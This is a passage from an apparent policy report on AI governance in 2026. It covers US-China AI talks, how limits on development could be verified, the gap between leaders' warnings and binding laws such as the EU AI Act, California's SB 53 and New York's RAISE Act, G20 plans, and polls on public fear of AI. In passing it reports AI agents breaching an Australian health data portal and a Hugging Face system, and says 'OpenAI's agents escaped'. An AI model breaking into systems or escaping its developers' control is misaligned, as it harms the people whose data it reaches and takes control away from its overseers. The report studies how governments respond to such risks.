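Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed at their Beijing summit in May to open a dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that he particularly wanted to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two governments added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and scheduled the next round of talks for November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China described the channel and the talks in similar terms, but it declined to adopt Trump's phrase "super intelligence".

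The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and InfoCom noted that the White House also didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. This is realistic, because Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

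By 11 November Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November has taken place. At Shenzhen Xi told Trump that they should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), although he had left the subject out of his public speeches there. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough.

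Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. It is also almost impossible to check. An inspector could not tell whether a drone would wait for a human decision in a war, because its owner could change the software in minutes.

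Nothing the two governments have agreed to would slow down anyone's AI research. McGuire suspects that September's modest results are close to the most the present relationship allows. The incident channel could still help, because governments that keep hearing about each other's near misses may come to fear the same accident. If they did, they would be in a stag hunt, where each would be willing to slow down if it could see that the other had.

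### What would settle it

Inspection can supply that assurance only if inspectors would notice a breach quickly enough. Suppose American companies agreed to a limit, or Congress imposed one, and the embedded evaluators at each company reported every month on whether it had complied. A company that broke the limit just after a report would gain about four weeks before its rivals knew, a third of a 13-week lead. With quarterly reports, it could gain all 13 weeks. The evaluators would need to see when training runs started, how much computing power they used and what each new model was doing, but they could tell competitors only whether the company had kept to the limit.

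Inspections between countries could be slower. If China is six to 12 months behind, a breach that took two months to discover would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead. The harder problem is getting inspectors in, because neither government has offered to admit any, and both would have to let foreigners count chips in data centres that may also be used for military work. A trial at one or two civilian sites would be a modest start, and would reveal more about whether verification works than another year of statements about human control.

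The companies can act before there is a treaty or law, as Altman did when he matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, although that was a much smaller concession than delaying a model would be. If OpenAI or Google postponed a comparable training run by about six weeks, and evaluators confirmed both delays, the American companies' situation would look much more like a stag hunt, in which each will cooperate if assured that the others will, than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the others do. Founders could then no longer say that their rivals would never stop. If rivals instead use Anthropic's delay to overtake it, the case for relying on voluntary restraint will be very weak, and Congress will have to impose the same delay on all of them.

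## Whether leaders' warnings have led to binding rules

Sunak, Macron and Burnham have warned about frontier AI, but none of their warnings has yet led to a rule that a frontier company could be fined for breaking. The European Union, California and New York have passed such rules, mostly without a head of government warning that AI might escape human control.

### Promises and results

| Date | Leader | Promise | Result by early December 2026 | Does it bind AI companies? |
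|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | A state testing institute and shared work on frontier risks | AISI tests models, but Britain has no frontier AI law | No |
| May 2024 | Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea | Companies will publish safety frameworks and hold back models they cannot make safe enough | Most signatories have published frameworks | No |
| July 2024 | Keir Starmer | A law on the most powerful models | No bill | No |
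| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | An international body, and AI "always under human control" | WAICO, with 38 signatories by November | No |
| October 2026 | Burnham's ministers | A power to gather information about incidents involving AI agents | A clause in a bill still before Parliament on 30 November | Not yet |
| November 2026 | Emmanuel Macron | Shared evaluations, incident alerts and ways to interrupt models | The Paris Call | No |
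| November 2026 | Andy Burnham | A Manchester Compact by 28 November 2027 | Four proposed guardrails | No |

The companies made their strongest promise at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted together. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each would say which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep those risks down. Several missed the deadline. The promise to hold back a model is the only one in the table that would stop a dangerous system, but each company decides for itself whether it has kept that promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, and no government had any legal means of enforcing it.

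The Paris Call is more detailed than the Bletchley declaration. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers committed to telling the public about their models' capabilities and known risks, letting qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and building ways to interrupt them. The signatories will put evaluation results, except sensitive ones, in a shared public repository. Macron's office said this was the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response, but that seems to conflict with the Seoul commitments, which the Call itself cites. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties.

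In Paris, governments also promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. The promise about responsibility could matter most, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it even without inspections. But governments have to change their laws to keep that promise, and none has said when it will.

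### The British bill that never came

Sunak never promised a frontier AI law, but Starmer's government did in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation. It said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, then there was talk of a consultation in late 2025, but neither appeared. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill. Burnham has not introduced one since he took office in July.

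Instead, ministers have added AI to a cyber security bill. Digital Policy Alert records that the government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 17 July 2024, in the same speech as the promise on powerful models, and introduced it in Parliament on 12 November 2025. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that MPs gave it a third reading in June 2026 and the Lords began examining it in detail in September. On 30 November, more than 28 months after announcing the bill, the government was still promising to pass it.

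The government tabled the AI clause late, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the aim was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Consultation and secondary legislation are to follow, so companies will not yet know exactly what they must do when the bill passes.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident.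 When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

Miller's reading fits the government's stated purpose better. If he is right, the clause would have helped Britain investigate a breach like the Hugging Face one, but not prevent it. He also points out that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) says the government announced in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses. Miller sells security software, so he has an interest in more monitoring, but he is right that near misses are the least harmful way to learn about a risk.

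Peers wanted stronger powers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems and data centres. The government rejected this "kill switch". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch can work only if countries agree when and how to use it. That seems too strong, because although a minister in London could not turn off a model running in Virginia, the minister could cut British hospitals off from it, and that might be enough to protect them.

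Lord Tarassenko's amendments, described in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, dealt with statutory powers for AISI. The case for them has grown stronger since Sunak praised the companies for granting access. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute this year, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government has since promised AISI another £120 million. The money will pay for testers and computers but does not require companies to hand over their models.

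Burnham's ministers have not ruled out legislation. In September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said on 12 October, quoted in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. But on 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

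### Where binding rules exist

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
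| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, on a similar test | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself, and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. (Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

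But the duties mostly depend on a company selling or offering a model in Europe. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for internal use, so the duties might not have covered it. Although the EU can keep a dangerous model off its own market, it can't stop an American company from training one.

In July 2026 the EU also postponed a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Those duties will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, so the delay doesn't mean Europe has given up on regulating frontier AI. But it does show that deadlines set in law can also be moved when businesses complain that they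 aren't ready.

California's SB 53 is weaker than the AI Act but covers more of what companies do internally. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

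California cannot block a model under SB 53, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. Anthropic will soon owe SpaceXAI that much for about 14 minutes of computing capacity. A large company would probably fear bad publicity and lawsuits more than the fine. New York's law is similar, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has added its own disclosure law, SB 315, and California enacted more AI bills in September 2026.

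Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but it has refused to stop states from enforcing theirs. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one on 1 July. Supporters tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he used it to threaten some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

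Bills to restrict frontier companies have done no better in Congress. The Sanders bill is stuck in committee, and ITPro mentions an "AI Kill Switch Act" that American lawmakers proposed after OpenAI's agents escaped. A California law is currently the closest thing the United States has to a national rule, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the state. The White House Accord requests controls from the same companies, but nobody can enforce them.

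These laws would let outsiders know more about AI, and in Europe they could keep a model off the market, but none of them would slow AI down. No government has yet adopted anything like Amodei's waiting period or his limit on capabilities that outpace safety.

### Why words outrun law

Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, and a strict law might lead foreign companies to release their models elsewhere. Smith cites GovAI research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

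Those figures are less alarming than they look. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%, although other rules on data or online safety might. The EU has one, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. The EU also hosts very few frontier companies, but it regulates the American ones by setting conditions on access to its customers. Britain is a smaller market, but The Business Times describes it as the third largest for AI. Britain lacks the jurisdiction to forbid a training run in California, but that does much less to explain why it has not required companies to let AISI test the models they sell to British customers.

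Governments also want AI for economic growth. techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, described growth as the main aim of the legislative programme announced in May. When Starmer confirmed in November 2025 that Britain would host the G20, the UK government titled its announcement *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. Ten months later, Burnham made AI central to the G20. A minister who wants data centres and start-ups will be reluctant to begin with a law that investors might dislike, even one that would cover only a handful of companies.

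The slowness of legislatures only partly excuses the delay in making binding rules. The British cyber bill has taken 28 months so far. If AI had kept to the slower rate that AISI first measured, the length of cyber tasks it could complete alone would have grown about elevenfold in that time. However, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, because ministers and the opposition agreed that they could not wait. Ministers never introduced the frontier AI bill, so Parliament's slowness does not explain why it failed to become law.

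Washington's objections seem to matter more for Britain. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In his first UN speech, in September 2026, Burnham announced his plans for AI at the G20 and a new AI defence partnership with the United States. A dispute over regulating American companies would make that partnership harder to run. The EU had less reason to hesitate, because its law was well advanced before Trump returned to office.

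### Did the promises prepare the ground?

Supporters of summits can argue, as Sunak did, that nobody could have written a sensible law in 2023. Companies first had to work out what a safety framework should contain, and testers had to learn how to examine a model. On this view, institutes and voluntary commitments come first, and legislators turn the commitments into legal duties once it is clear what works.

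The dates partly support the idea that voluntary commitments led to binding rules. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, companies at the Seoul summit promised frameworks in May 2024, and Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a document very similar to those they had already promised, so legislators did not have to guess whether companies could produce one. South Korea's legislature passed a general AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and it took effect in January 2026.

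When the Seoul summit took place, California legislators had already been considering SB 1047 for three months. The bill would have required safety plans, and the companies' own policies probably helped its drafters more than anything a head of government did. South Korean politicians had also been working on AI legislation for years before the summit.

The European case fits the argument worst. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. In November 2023, Macron's government had joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace binding rules on the most capable models with codes of conduct. The voluntary work became useful later, when experts drew on company frameworks to write the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the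 Act.

Voluntary commitments have helped legislators write better laws, but there is little evidence that the commitments lead legislators to pass laws. Britain is the clearest example. It founded the first AI safety institute and hosted the first AI safety summit, but three years later it has no law for its testers to enforce, even though they are better than almost anyone else's.

### What the G20 can do

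Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to agree on principles that each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

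The G20 has no treaty, no court and no power to impose fines. Its leaders issue a declaration, normally by consensus, and each government decides what to do about it. Its strength is its membership, which includes the United States, China and the EU. The members produce almost all frontier AI and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), 85% of the world's economic output.

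The banking precedent shows how a declaration can become law. After the London summit of April 2009, the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, worked out how much capital banks should hold. G20 leaders endorsed the new standards in November 2010, and countries began phasing them in from January 2013 through their own laws and regulations. The network of testing institutes that the Paris Call proposes to build on could work out the standards for AI. If leaders endorsed finished standards in Manchester and governments then moved at the same speed, the first binding rules would arrive in about January 2030. Anyone who takes AISI's letter seriously would consider that too late, so Burnham would need governments to start legislating before the summit.

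The 2009 precedent also makes the G20 look more able to act on AI than it is. Its leaders pledged $1.1 trillion for the world economy that year, and they could act quickly because the money was theirs to lend. But most G20 governments have no frontier AI companies of their own to restrain.

The United States could refuse to join a global AI compact. It boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. Mohan's *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (2025) reports that the other leaders adopted a declaration there over American objections and that Argentina pulled out of the negotiations. At the same summit, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact with human oversight and auditable systems. A year later, Burnham proposed his own compact. Other countries could again go ahead without the United States, but a compact on frontier AI would achieve very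 little without the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Burnham has admitted that it will be hard to find rules that both Washington and Beijing accept, according to ПРАЙМ's *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026), a Russian summary of an Economist article.

The G20 cannot create a world regulator, so a reasonable test of its Manchester meeting is whether the United States, China, the EU and Britain agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and how quickly a company must report it. Each would also need to name the law it will use and the date that law takes effect, and they should agree to publish who has complied. Trump and Xi could accept these terms without letting a foreign inspector into a data centre. A declaration that endorsed the four guardrails without dates or laws would leave the Compact in the same position as the Seoul commitments.

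Burnham's government could do one part without other countries' agreement by giving AISI a legal right to test any frontier model before a company offers it in Britain, with fines for companies that refuse. Parliament could pass this law well before November 2027. Some companies might then release their models later in Britain. But at the summit, Burnham would be asking other leaders to copy a law, which is easier to take seriously than a fifth set of principles.

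## How the public receives the warnings

Polls suggest that voters would accept much stricter rules on AI than most governments have passed. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most Britons fear that it could eventually threaten humanity. But few people rank AI among their most important political issues, so politicians risk little by doing nothing about it. It is unclear how much of the worry comes from leaders' warnings.

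### What people fear

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling body run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about the pace of AI development and the government's priorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds detail. In November, the science magazine Naked Science and the polling company Russian Field asked people in Russia about loss of control over AI. YouGov had asked Britons about AI as a threat to humanity the previous December.

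| Country and date | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| United States, same poll | 2,140 adults | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Russia, 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 adults | Are fears that AI's further development could escape human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated, 10% unsure |
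| Britain, December 2025 | 1,287 adults | How concerned are you that AI could eventually threaten humanity? | 75% concerned, 20% not |

Only the Russian respondents were asked whether they think the fear of losing control is justified. People can think AI is moving too fast for other reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

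CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A larger share worried that people would use models to harm others, and the evidence for that fear is stronger.

Public opinion on AI in Britain and the United States is not typical of the rest of the world. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that AI products and services make 62% of Britons nervous, against an average of 50% across 32 countries, and excite only 29%, against an average of 51%. Other English-speaking countries are also more anxious than most. When Burnham asks the G20 for a compact, many of the other leaders will probably have voters who are keener on AI than his.

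### The same fear, at 75% and at 9%

The British figure of 75% depends heavily on how YouGov asked. The pollster named the danger and then asked people whether it concerned them. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked Britons to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, about as many as would mention natural disasters.

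The surveys were more than a year apart, and people can be concerned about a possible threat without ranking it among the three most likely causes of extinction. But the gap is so large that many people who express concern when a pollster raises the subject probably weren't thinking about it beforehand. A politician who quotes the 75% can fairly claim that voters share the worry, but not that they think about it much.

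Small changes in a poll's wording can make little difference. In 2023 YouGov repeated an American poll about AI ending the human race. It removed wording that assumed this was possible and dropped earlier questions that might have alarmed people. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

### Slower, but not stopped

CBS News found that Americans preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In December 2025, pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between the two aims. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, about 80% preferred a careful approach, and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Amodei also wants both to slow down and to stay ahead of China, so people who want both aren't necessarily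 confused.

These answers are discouraging for anyone who wants a general halt, but they are weak evidence about support for a ban on superintelligence, which could leave existing products alone. In a September 2023 poll of 1,118 American voters, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, commissioned the poll. The result is now three years old, and many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence before the pollster described it.

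Few people trust AI companies to manage the danger on their own. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants.

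The public rates American politicians little better on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Voters agree much more about wanting restraint than about who should impose it. When the Fox poll asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president.

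### Whether the worry divides by party

Most people have little time to study AI, so many take their view from politicians they already trust. Political scientists call this following a party cue. These cues tend to influence people most when an issue is new, their opinions about it are weak, and the parties' leaders clearly disagree.

Opinions about AI seem loosely held. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo in October 2025, most thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day. But 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025), so at least a tenth must have given both answers. The answers are compatible if people destroy humanity using an AI less intelligent than humans, but probably few respondents had that in mind.

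In September, Trump dismissed AI guardrails and then rejected global control of AI at the United Nations, giving Republicans a clear cue. AP-NORC began interviewing two days after the UN speech and found that 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to value economic growth and competition with China, both of which Trump emphasises.

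The parties are 22 points apart on the pace of AI, but a majority of each disagrees with Trump. It isn't clear whether he widened the gap. Democrats already favoured caution more than Republicans did in Fox's poll nine months earlier, but Fox asked a different question, so the two gaps can't be compared. Republicans also received mixed cues, because more than 60 of Trump's allies had asked him in May for mandatory testing. Pollsters could measure his influence by telling a random half of a Republican sample about his position before asking the whole sample how fast AI should develop.

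### Whether the worry moves votes

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Because 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have had other reasons for naming AI, perhaps concern about their jobs.

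British voters also have priorities other than AI risk. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked people in June 2026 about the important issues facing the country, they most often chose the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%).

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered in the 2026 American midterms. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. But in exit polls, a majority called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both can be right, because a voter can name only one top issue but any number of major factors. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). *Exit polls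 show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the Democrats' victory mainly to the economy and Trump.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but this is weak evidence that voters fear losing control of AI. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed having data centres in their communities. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

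The same survey linked opposition to data centres with an intention to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party loyalty and ideology. This correlation doesn't establish cause, since opposition to data centres may have pushed people towards the Democrats, or dislike of Trump may have led them both to oppose data centres and to favour the Democrats. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't.

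Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. A legislator who votes for strict AI rules probably won't win or lose many votes by it. That gives lobbyists and donors, who care about the subject much more than the average voter does, plenty of room to influence legislators.

### What warnings change

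A warning can make people believe in a danger, make them support rules against it, or change how much they trust the person who gives it. These effects don't have to go together. Someone might believe Amodei's warning that AI is dangerous but trust him less because he builds it.

The best evidence on how the public receives these warnings is about what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about harms AI already causes, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of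 the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a one-to-five scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These increases are equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger third study.

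The experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. They don't show how such talk affects legislators who have little time for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines in a single survey, so they can't show whether the effect lasts.

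There is less evidence on the second effect, support for rules. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but their article concentrates on beliefs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public for long. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Their employers include advocacy groups with an interest in such messages, but the advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely. If the advice is right, Burnham would win more support by talking about the attack on the benefits ministry than about recursive self-improvement.

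The third effect, trust in the speaker, is harder to judge from these polls. They show that people distrust AI companies, but not whether the founders' warnings increased or reduced that distrust.

### Whether leaders lead opinion

According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. His name might have raised agreement, because he knows the technology and is warning about his own product, or lowered it, because people suspect hype. To find out, researchers would need to show other people the same prediction under a different name or with no name.

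An experiment could give four random groups the same warning about losing control of AI, attributing it to a prime minister for one group, a scientist for another, a company head for the third and nobody for the fourth. A fifth group would read no warning. Researchers would then ask all five groups how likely the danger was, whether they would accept slower or more expensive AI products to reduce it, and how much they trusted each kind of speaker. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce differences of up to about four percentage points, so a smaller study might miss a real effect. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

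Polls taken before and after real warnings can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of other news. YouGov (2023) recorded a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival in the year of the extinction statement, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT that year. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked another increase to "a series of warnings". Any rise in British worry this December will be just as hard to interpret, because Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee days after the attack on the benefits ministry.

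The public favored slowing AI development before most leaders did. In August 2023, 72% of American voters wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Anthropic's Jack Clark said at the time that elite and popular opinion seemed to diverge. Amodei did not call for a slowdown until three years later, so his call probably didn't create the public demand for one, but that doesn't mean he was following the polls.

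To find out whether politicians follow voters, researchers would also need to know what politicians privately believe. *Newsweek* published a scorecard of American lawmakers' positions before the midterms, but public positions are partly meant for voters. An anonymous survey of legislators, repeated every few months alongside a poll of voters, would be more informative. The politicians would probably be following if voters' worry regularly rose first and legislators' statements then changed while their private beliefs stayed the same. If legislators' beliefs changed first, and voters who had heard their warnings then changed their views more than similar voters who had not, that would be good evidence that the politicians were leading.
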